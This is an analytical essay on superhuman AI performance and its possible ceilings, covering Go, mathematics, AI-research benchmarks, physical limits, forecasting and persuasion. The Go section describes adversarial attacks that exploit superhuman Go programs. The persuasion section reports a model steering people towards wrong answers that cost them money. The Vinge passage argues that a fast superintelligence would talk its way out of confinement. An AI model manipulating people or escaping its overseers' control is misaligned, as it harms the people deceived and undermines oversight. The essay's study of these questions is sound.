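The time machines take to cross the range of human skill varies widely between fields. AI Impacts (2020) gives about twenty years for the video game StarCraft, from beginner to high professional level, and three years for labelling images, from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. A forecaster therefore can't apply the figure from one field to another.

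Grace argues from the October result that AlphaGo was by then better than any person. If the May version would have won more than 11% of games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half. The argument seems reasonable, but it assumes that strength is a single quantity, so that a player who beats the stronger of two opponents will also beat the weaker.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that they won over 97% of their games against KataGo but lose easily to amateurs. KataGo beats amateurs, so a single rating for each player cannot account for all three results.

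Most of these wins use a cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. The attack still won games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. People can also learn the defence quickly, and a strong player can explain it to a novice.

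Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. The program stopped losing to the original adversary, but a retrained one won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones.
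- The researchers then ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. KataGo learned to beat every earlier adversary almost always. A fresh adversary won 81% of games at a moderate search depth, after using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, a vision transformer, and trained it to professional level. Cyclic attacks beat that too.

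The repairs made attacks harder, particularly against deep search. But the programs seem to have learned each variant of the attack separately, whereas a person learns the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that those copies never create.

A planner can conclude that a system can be far above people on average and still have failures that a person would avoid, even within one narrow task. Those failures can also stay hidden for years. In this case, people could exploit the weakness only after a machine found it.

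Karlsson connects a burst of creativity among human Go players to the release of Leela Zero, an open-source program that let players build tools showing its reasoning as it chose moves. The only evidence is that the two coincided, but the explanation fits the study with the grandmasters, who learned from AlphaZero's calculations as well as its moves.

### Mathematics in 2026

Research mathematicians have no ratings, but how long a problem went unsolved gives some idea of how far its solution goes beyond what people had managed. Four results from 2026 stand out.

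Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number of pairs of points in a plane that are exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May. The Decoder reported that month, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

The Jacobian conjecture is that if a system of polynomials can be reversed near every point, another system of polynomials reverses it everywhere. By July, people using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample showing that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao wrote that month in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample takes very little time to check, but that brute force would almost certainly not have found it.

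In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents the proof and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean version was ready one day after the proof. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved it only up to three dimensions, in 2025.

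In December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. An internal Claude model found an operator that does not. The argument is five pages long. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a formal version passed computer checks.

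At least two of these four results are short or quick to check, although one might have expected superhuman mathematics to be thousands of pages long and beyond anyone's understanding. Three of the four are disproofs, which often rest on one clever construction that is hard to find but much easier to verify. This is good news for supervision, but it may partly reflect which problems are solved first. The fourth, the proof of local smoothing, had to establish a general statement. Lean guarantees that the proof is correct, but how much specialists can learn from it is a separate question, because Lean would also accept a proof that nobody understood.

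The results show that it was possible to do mathematics better than the best people, and that AI quickly did so. We can't calculate a success rate from them, because a list of solved problems leaves out the failed attempts.

Work on elliptic curves has gone more slowly. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* reported that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. The searches relied on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies introduced in 2006.

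This is a counterexample to the idea that AI advances quickly wherever answers are easy to check. Anyone can verify a new record by confirming that the listed solutions fit the equation and are independent, yet the searches raised the record by only three. That number may understate the progress, because each extra point of rank could be far harder to reach than the one before. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, so slow progress could mean that the searchers are near one, or that they lack a better idea than the one from 2006.

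### AI research

AI research is the field that matters most for forecasts of takeoff. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of it, skill at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results.

Each participant, human or AI, received a research problem, such as selecting training data for a language model, and up to 40 hours on one chip. Participants described their experiments in words, and the same coding agent wrote the code for everyone, ran it and reported the results, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of the eight problems, and the best attempt at each became the human standard.

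Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, which makes it fairly certain that the model was more efficient but leaves the size of its lead uncertain. The average AI run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human one. GPT-4, from 2023, had an efficiency of 0.03 by the same measure, so AI went from far below the best expert attempts to above them in about three years.

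By this measure, efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But the final scores, which ignore how much computing a model used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Forecasters who use only one of these figures will get very different pictures of where AI research is heading, depending on which they choose. Efficiency is the better guide when computing time is scarce, while the final score is better for judging whether AI can reach results that people can't.

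Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a model label 540 AI submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. A search of about 1,600 further experiments found none either. Of the human submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one, so none of those was an invention either. The problems may reward combining what already exists, so the test can't show whether AI would fall behind people on work that needs a new idea.

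Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that were unusually easy to score, and participants could see how well each attempt had done. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and no human expert attempted the harder version, so people's efficiency might have fallen just as much.

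### Failing at what people find easy

Like the Go programs, general models have blind spots, but theirs are spread across many tasks, and average scores tend to hide them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. On a single try, the five best models each answered between 96% and 98% correctly. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right on repeated tries and also got close variants right.

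For comparison, someone with a 97% chance of success on each of five independent attempts would get all five right about 86% of the time, so a small error rate is enough to produce such a drop. Small error rates matter a great deal for long projects, where one mistake in a hundred steps can ruin the result, and much less for mathematics, where a system can try many times and needs only one proof that passes the check.

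Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. Still, models from the same year as these proofs made mistakes on questions that most people would find trivial. AI capabilities have remained uneven well after AI surpassed experts at some of the hardest tasks.

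### From single fields to general intelligence

Apart from the exam, all these cases come from fields where answers are easy to check. Much of what a superintelligence might do, such as running a country's economy or persuading a hostile government, would be hard to check. Whether the evidence applies to such tasks depends on why machines did so well in these cases.

In the article on AI and the limits of prediction, Sotala argued from research on human expertise that there is generally a lot of room to improve on human performance. On this account, experts have learned patterns that tell them what matters in a situation, and they combine these patterns to simulate what will happen. People can only simulate about three causes and six steps at a time, probably because their working memory is small. A system with more working memory could simulate far more. Modest improvements may also make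 a large difference. In the forecasting tournament, the best volunteers predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away, although they probably did not consider vastly more factors.

The width of the birth canal and the energy that neurons use limit the size of human brains. Sotala also argues that these limits have nothing to do with the point at which more intelligence stops being useful, so it would be surprising if they coincided. Within the human range, more ability keeps helping. Among the most able 1% in a long study of gifted children, 3% of the top quarter later got tenure at a leading American university, compared with 0.4% of the bottom quarter.

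The coincidence argument is convincing, but it supports only the existence of room for improvement above the human level, not its size. The tenure figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because universities give a limited number of posts to the highest-ranked candidates, so a slight advantage in ability could decide who gets the job. Sotala also made more modest claims in a revised version of the paper. In the first abstract, he suggested that AI might master fields that are too hard for people and called a rise to dominance within days or weeks plausible, but in the revised abstract he claims only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence.

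The greatest difficulty comes from Sotala's own account of expertise, in which practice builds skill only when feedback shows what went wrong. Weather forecasters and chess players get such feedback and become very good, while clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts get little and gain much less from experience. In one study that Sotala cites, experts did no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. A larger memory would not by itself supply the missing feedback.

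Sotala replies that the boundary can move. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, and AI could learn about people from the enormous record of their behaviour online. In 2016 Sotala suggested that combining theorem provers with learned intuition might eventually produce superhuman mathematical ability, which now looks like a good prediction. But mathematics has close to ideal feedback, so both Sotala and a sceptic should have expected success there.

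Evidence from fields with poor feedback would be more informative, and the little that exists is mixed. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models produce better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

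Both results fit the view that AI is weaker where feedback is poor. But tests like *IdeaTaste* could hardly show AI doing better than people, because they treat human choices as the correct answers. A model with better ideas than the research community would also get a low score. Anthropic's TASTE, a set of 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research, has the same problem. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the preferred answers 77% of the time, and a model with better judgment than theirs would appear to make frequent mistakes. Finding out whether AI can choose research questions better than people would require pursuing both sets of questions and waiting to see which produced better results.

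## Working out where ceilings lie

A machine that outperforms people at a task shows that the task had headroom. No machine has yet shown this for many of the tasks that matter most, so a forecaster has to ask what could stop a system from doing them well. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give two reasons why a task may have little headroom. People may already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or it may be so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Guessing the numbers in a fair lottery is an extreme case of the second.

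Scores alone can reveal only one of these. If the best people get nearly full marks, little headroom remains. If everyone does badly, the task may be impossible, or nobody may have found the method yet. Before antibiotics, all doctors were bad at curing blood poisoning, but better treatment was possible. To claim a low ceiling, a forecaster needs a reason that doesn't depend on how badly people have done so far. Such reasons differ greatly in strength:

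| Kind of limit | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Nothing, though a slightly different task may escape it |
| Physical law | Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy | New physics, or a method the law doesn't cover |
| Unproved conjecture | Some puzzles have no fast general solution | A proof that the conjecture is false |
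| Present obstacle | Data on a skill are scarce | Money, time or a better method |

### What the halting problem rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. D then runs for ever if H answers that the program stops, and otherwise stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H cannot exist. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the proof applies however H works.

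The theorem shows that no single method can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A related theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs do, such as whether they will ever leak a password. People can still answer such questions for particular programs, or write programs in a restricted style that makes the answers easy to prove. They can also easily find out whether a program stops within a billion steps by running it for that many steps.

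The halting problem is little help in forecasting how far intelligence could exceed the human level, because nobody has shown that people can solve it either. It does imply that a universal safety checker for software is impossible. But a company that wants to check one system it built itself has a different and possibly much easier task.

Theorems can also set a numerical ceiling. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or square tables of numbers, takes about n³ multiplications by the school method. Researchers had hoped to lower the exponent from 3 to nearly 2. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), by the computer scientist Bill Gasarch, recounts how quickly AI settled the matter. Google DeepMind reached an exponent of about 2.371 in August 2026, and OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI proved that any arithmetic circuit, which can only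 add, subtract, multiply and divide, needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions for this task. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, compared with a trillion by the school method.

Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the result disproved the old conjecture that computers could multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write down the entries. The result leaves open whether circuits that work on individual bits could do better. Gasarch had expected either a further improvement or a long period without one, which would gradually persuade people that 2.25 was the best possible exponent. The possibility of a proof had not occurred to him. AI can establish limits as well as remove them, though forecasters tend to imagine only the removal.

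### The minimum energy of a computation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

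Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound, the minimum needed to erase a bit. Nvidia's B200, a chip for AI data centres, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 1,000 watts, so each operation takes about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The number of bits an operation erases depends on the circuit. If it is a thousand, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, and the chip uses about 150,000 times as much. On that assumption, a data centre running at the bound could do a year's work of a B200 data centre in under four minutes on the same power.

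In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu added up the energy lost to switching transistors, charging wires and leakage, and estimated that the standard type of chip could become about 200 times as efficient as it was then. By that estimate, chip designers will reach the limits of silicon long before they reach Landauer's limit.

Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase information, falls with temperature, though cooling also uses energy. Because the bound applies only to erasure, a computer that could run all its steps backwards might avoid most of this energy use. A forecaster can use the bound to work out how much computing a given power supply allows, but not what a system could achieve with it.

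### Chaos and the weather

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in the universe and could calculate the whole future from it. Heninger and Johnson reply that approximate knowledge of the present doesn't always give even approximate knowledge of the future. Every instrument has finite precision, every calculation involves rounding, and quantum effects make some uncertainty at the scale of atoms unavoidable. In a chaotic system, these small errors grow exponentially and can make the forecast useless.

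Suppose forecast errors double every two days. An initial error e then grows to e × 2^(t/2) after t days, and the forecast is useful until the error exceeds what the user can accept. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. A millionfold improvement extends it by about 40 days, and a billionfold improvement by about 60, so the gain grows only with the logarithm of the improvement in accuracy.

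In the real atmosphere, each improvement in measurement may extend the forecast by less than the last. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz pointed out in 1969 that errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. If halving the initial error adds two days to the forecast, halving it again adds one, and the next halving adds half a day, then the total gain can never exceed four days. If errors doubled at a steady rate, a long forecast would require extremely precise measurements, but under Lorenz's argument no measurement could extend the forecast past a fixed ceiling.

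Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when local historical averages do better. Meteorologists have usually put the ultimate limit for day-by-day forecasts at around two weeks. Vonich and Hakim challenged that figure in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), using GraphCast, a Google DeepMind program that learned to forecast from past weather.

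1. They ran GraphCast from the recorded state of the atmosphere, twice a day throughout 2020.
2. They compared each forecast with what happened next.
3. They adjusted the starting state slightly to make the forecast fit better, and repeated this many times.
4. They measured how long the improved forecasts stayed useful.

The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. But step 3 uses weather that a real forecaster wouldn't know yet. The adjustments may have corrected flaws in GraphCast as well as errors in the records. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to another program, Pangu-Weather, the reduction in error peaked at 21%, four days into the forecast.

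In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig introduced tiny errors into Pangu-Weather and found that they grew much more slowly than in physics-based simulations. A model with this flaw would make the weather seem predictable without limit. GraphCast may have the same flaw, so the 30-day result is better evidence that today's starting data could be improved than that the two-week limit is wrong.

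Averages can be predictable even when chaos rules out detailed forecasts. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but the average rainfall for that month is fairly predictable. A superintelligence could be better than people at predicting such averages. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some systems the averages also change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Even those systems may have a few predictable patterns, and a superintelligence might find some that people have missed.

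### How the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

For some problems, computer scientists had strong beliefs about a ceiling but no proof. One was 3-SAT, which asks whether a set of statements can each be assigned true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition names three statements or their negations and requires at least one of them to hold, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n statements there are 2ⁿ possible assignments, so checking them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

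Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. Under this hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. Better methods could reduce the exponent, but could not avoid exponential growth. Under a stronger version, SETH, no method does much better than trying all 2ⁿ choices as the conditions get longer.

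Both are false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, with a version in Lean. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time as roughly 2 raised to a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c works. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found the paper's central method on 16 October without human input, while producing 14 million tokens (word fragments). Both methods also count the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

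The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant ignored, it is about 0.97 for a million statements, which saves almost nothing. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's settings that the method amounts to trying every choice unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 statements or conditions, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will beat the programs engineers already use for such puzzles.

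The new method damaged theory, because researchers had derived many other limits from ETH and SETH. For example, they had shown that if ETH is true, no method can find a group of k mutual acquaintances in a large network much faster than by checking every group of that size. SETH similarly supported limits on how fast two long strings of text or DNA can be compared. These limits may still be true, but they have lost their support. The new method does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT requires too many extra statements.

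Two related conjectures were refuted at about the same time. The first was that no method could do much better than n² steps on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The second put a similar limit of n³ on finding the shortest routes between every pair of n points in a network. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. On a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves less than 2% of the steps.

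Gasarch had drafted his reasons for believing these limits two years earlier. One was that many people had tried and failed to beat them, and the rest were personal opinion. Failed attempts are good evidence that a better method is hard for people to find, but much weaker evidence that none exists, which is the claim that matters for a superintelligence. Nobody could easily tell whether a better method was impossible or just hard to find until a stronger searcher came along. A forecaster who used ETH as a ceiling for superintelligence would have been treating a limit on human ingenuity as a limit on what is possible.

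Other conjectured limits turned out to be real. OpenAI proved the unique games conjecture, according to which even approximate solutions to certain puzzles are hard to find, so one of the four beliefs on Gasarch's list was right. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved, on the same day in November, the long-standing conjecture that no arithmetic circuit of reasonable size can compute a quantity called the permanent for large tables of numbers. These cases are too few to show how often such conjectures fail, and they are not a random sample. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models solved fewer than one in ten of the problems they received before the early October release.

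P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check (the class NP) is also quick to solve (the class P). Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, and they have a stronger reason than they had for ETH, 3SUM or the shortest-routes conjecture. Any problem in NP can be rewritten as a puzzle like 3-SAT, so a fast method for that puzzle would make every problem in NP quick to solve. Gasarch finds this more convincing than the record of failed attempts, though it is not a proof.

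A planner who has to rely on a conjecture can assume a weaker version of it. Gasarch half-jokingly suggests replacing the n² limit for 3SUM with n^1.5, which would still be useful and is harder to refute. The planner can also ask whether the limit matters in practice, since these conjectures are about the hardest cases and real ones are often much easier. Fortnow can hardly think of a real problem, apart from breaking codes, that still needs a fast method for everything in NP, because AI and other techniques now handle the rest well enough.

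### Forecasting and persuasion

People more often claim low ceilings for social tasks, where no theorem applies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess is a poor guide to most of the world. They say that in many important tasks, much of the error is irreducible because events are partly random, and people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

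The Brier score measures forecasting accuracy as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, adjusts these scores for the difficulty of the questions. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, scored 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. From the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

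If AI matched superforecasters, that would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to become about as good as trained people and then stop improving. Whether they are right depends on how close the superforecasters' score of 0.081 is to the best possible. Suppose that, given all the evidence anyone could obtain, the true chance is 90% on every question. Someone who always says 90% then has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, and no intelligence could expect to do better. If the evidence would support 97%, the best expected score is about 0.03, and superforecasters could be beaten by a wide margin. Nobody knows the true chances, so the scores so far are consistent with superforecasters being either near the limit or far from it.

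How fast forecasting models improve after they match superforecasters would be stronger evidence about where the ceiling lies. Chess engines kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best human player. If forecasting models slow sharply at the level of superforecasters, and a shortage of data or computing doesn't explain it, that would support the claim that human forecasters are near the limit, while steady improvement past that level would count against it.

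The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid participants for correct answers on a quiz while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The human persuaders earned more if they succeeded. Participants followed the model more often than they followed the human persuaders, whether it argued for the right answer or a wrong one. Those it persuaded to give wrong answers lost money, which is a small example of persuading people against their own interests. But the human persuaders were motivated amateurs, so the study doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about trained people.

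In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes AI models more persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 participants. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The methods that worked best also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Gains of this size suggest the models had not reached a ceiling, at least for shifting opinions in a single conversation. It is much less certain how much they could shift behaviour over months while other people argue back.

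Heninger and Johnson offer a possible reason for a ceiling on manipulation. They note that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, and think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. That would make precise, long-term control of one person harder. But it would do little to protect an electorate, because shifting the average opinion of a million people by two points doesn't require predicting what any one of them will do.

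### Why known limits rarely settle a practical question

The strongest limits are little help in forecasting whether superintelligence could cure ageing, because no known theorem or physical law forbids a cure. Living bodies take in energy and already use some for repair, and bowhead whales can live for about 200 years.

Even if no law of physics rules out a cure for aging, that isn't evidence that a cure is feasible, much less that it would come soon. A trial to show that a treatment lets people of 60 live to 120 would take sixty years, unless researchers had a reliable early sign of success. Finding such a sign might require data that nobody has collected. A more intelligent system could choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but it could not learn how people age over decades just by thinking faster. Over the next twenty years, the need for experiments and data is therefore more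 likely to limit progress than physics is.

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which AI might stop improving:

| Ceiling | What sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments and may face chaos or unwinnable games | A perfect chess player can lose to an amateur if it starts without its queen and rooks |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | Energy and matter are finite and take time to reach | The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars |
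| Hardware paradigm | The best possible chip of one type may fall far short of physical limits | Silicon may stop well above Landauer's bound |
| Algorithmic paradigm | The best possible neural network may waste much of the computing it uses | Another method might do far more on the same chips |
| Training data | Records leave out much of what people know, especially what they never put into words | A surgeon's sense of touch |
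| Earlier limits | The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop its improvement early | A system that can't judge which of its own ideas are good |

Only the top row would apply to the ideal agent with the highest Legg-Hutter score. Ord argues that improvement could stop far below that row, whereas people writing about superintelligence often assume that it will continue until it gets there, and then treat the result as a perfect reasoner. Two projects might also stop at different levels because they started with different chips, methods or data. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord suggests that performance may level off on tasks where it can't.

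The lower rows are also the easiest to change, because researchers can collect more data or switch to another method. A plan that treats today's shortage of data as permanent could fail as badly as one that assumes a perfect reasoner.

### A procedure for one task

Suppose that a town on a river wants to know how far AI could improve its flood warnings. A forecaster could proceed as follows.

1. **State the task exactly, with its score, resources and deadline.** "Forecast floods" is too vague. "Say 20 days ahead whether the river will flood the town on a given day, more accurately than the historical frequency, by 2030" is a task that can have a ceiling.
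2. **Compare the best existing score with a perfect one.** If they nearly match, there is little headroom and the work is done. For floods 20 days ahead they are far apart.
3. **Find out what causes the gap.** Give the same data to better and worse forecasters. If the better ones gain a lot, skill still matters and a more intelligent system could probably gain too. If all of them improve only when they get better data, the town should look into sensors before it pays for a more intelligent system.
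4. **Sort the claimed limits.** Write down the exact wording of each one and decide whether it is a theorem, a physical law, a conjecture or a present obstacle. Here the growth of errors follows from the physics of the atmosphere, the exact doubling time is an estimate, and the small number of river gauges is a present obstacle.
5. **Convert each limit into the units of the task.** If errors double every two days, going from a 10-day to a 20-day forecast takes starting data that are 32 times as accurate. Landauer's bound leaves so much room that the town can ignore it.
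6. **Look for another way to reach the goal.** The town wants dry houses. Higher walls would help without any forecast, and so would knowing the odds of a flood in each month, which chaos may not prevent.
7. **Write the ceiling as a range.** Put the best performance that anyone has demonstrated at the bottom, and at the top the lowest level that a theorem or a well-tested law allows. Conjectures and present obstacles can affect where in the range the forecaster expects the result to fall, but they shouldn't lower the top.

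## Predicting outcomes without predicting a smarter agent's actions

A forecaster who knows roughly what the upper limits are may still have no idea what a system within them would do. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, doubted that anyone could know. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called the creation of minds greater than ours a point "where our models must be discarded", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Science-fiction writers had met the problem first. They had once been able to set things they could not imagine millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future" much sooner.

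Vinge called what Bostrom later named a speed superintelligence "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind, and Vinge doubted that a speeded-up dog would reach any human insight in a thousand years of thinking. He was willing to make predictions about the weak kind. He argued that nobody could keep such a mind locked up, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would eventually come up with some "helpful advice" that set him free. Vinge was confident of the escape even though he did not know what the advice would be.

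### Why nobody can predict every move

If you could predict exactly where a stronger chess player would move in any position, you could make those moves yourself and play just as well. Since you can't play that well, you can't predict all the moves. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) uses the same argument in a proof by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as a system that is by definition smarter than any person.

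An experiment with chess programs illustrates both halves of the argument. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a neural network on 15 billion examples to predict how the engine Stockfish would score each legal move. The network chose moves from these predictions, without looking ahead, and played at grandmaster level, with a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. Yet it matched Stockfish's top move only 63.5% of the time, according to *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025). If each guess were independent, the chance of matching 40 moves in a row would be about one in 80 million. Many of the misses probably did little harm, since a position can have several good moves.

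A reader of *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. That is true in theory, but it would take far too long, and the chess reasoning would still come from the program. The argument that observers can't predict a smarter agent's actions applies to what they can foresee through their own understanding in the time they have. It also rules out only complete prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that an observer can do better than chance.

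### Vingean uncertainty in numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can predict a smarter agent's exact actions, but argued that an observer can still know something. Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a more capable agent's actions while being fairly sure of their outcome.

If one chess player is rated 800 Elo points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is about 0.99, with a draw counting as half a point. If the stronger player has 37 legal moves, an observer who knows nothing about chess would give each one a probability of 2.7%. A decent amateur might give the most likely move 30%, and would still guess most moves wrong, despite being almost certain of the result. If the gap grew to 1,200 points, the expected score would rise to 0.999, but the amateur would be no better at guessing the next move.

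Yudkowsky (2008), in *Expected Creative Surprises*, used a thought experiment to show where confidence about a game's outcome comes from. A weak chess player writes down, for every position, how likely they think Garry Kasparov is to make each move. A computer then plays by drawing moves at random with those probabilities. The weak player's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but they should expect to lose to Kasparov and easily beat the computer.

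If Kasparov makes a move that the weak player rated at 1%, he has probably seen something good in it. If the computer makes the same move, it was chosen by a random draw and is probably bad. A surprising move should therefore lower the weak player's estimate of their chances against Kasparov but raise it against the computer. Probabilities for single moves leave out this link between a move and its merits, and the weak player can't fill it in because they can't work out the consequences of every move.

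### What the inference needs

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that the car will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. He doesn't need to know where the trip starts, but he does need to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, drives and plans well enough, and knows the city. Similarly, to predict the outcome of an AI's actions, a forecaster needs to know the AI's goal and the rules of the setting it acts in, and there must be enough room for skill to affect the result.

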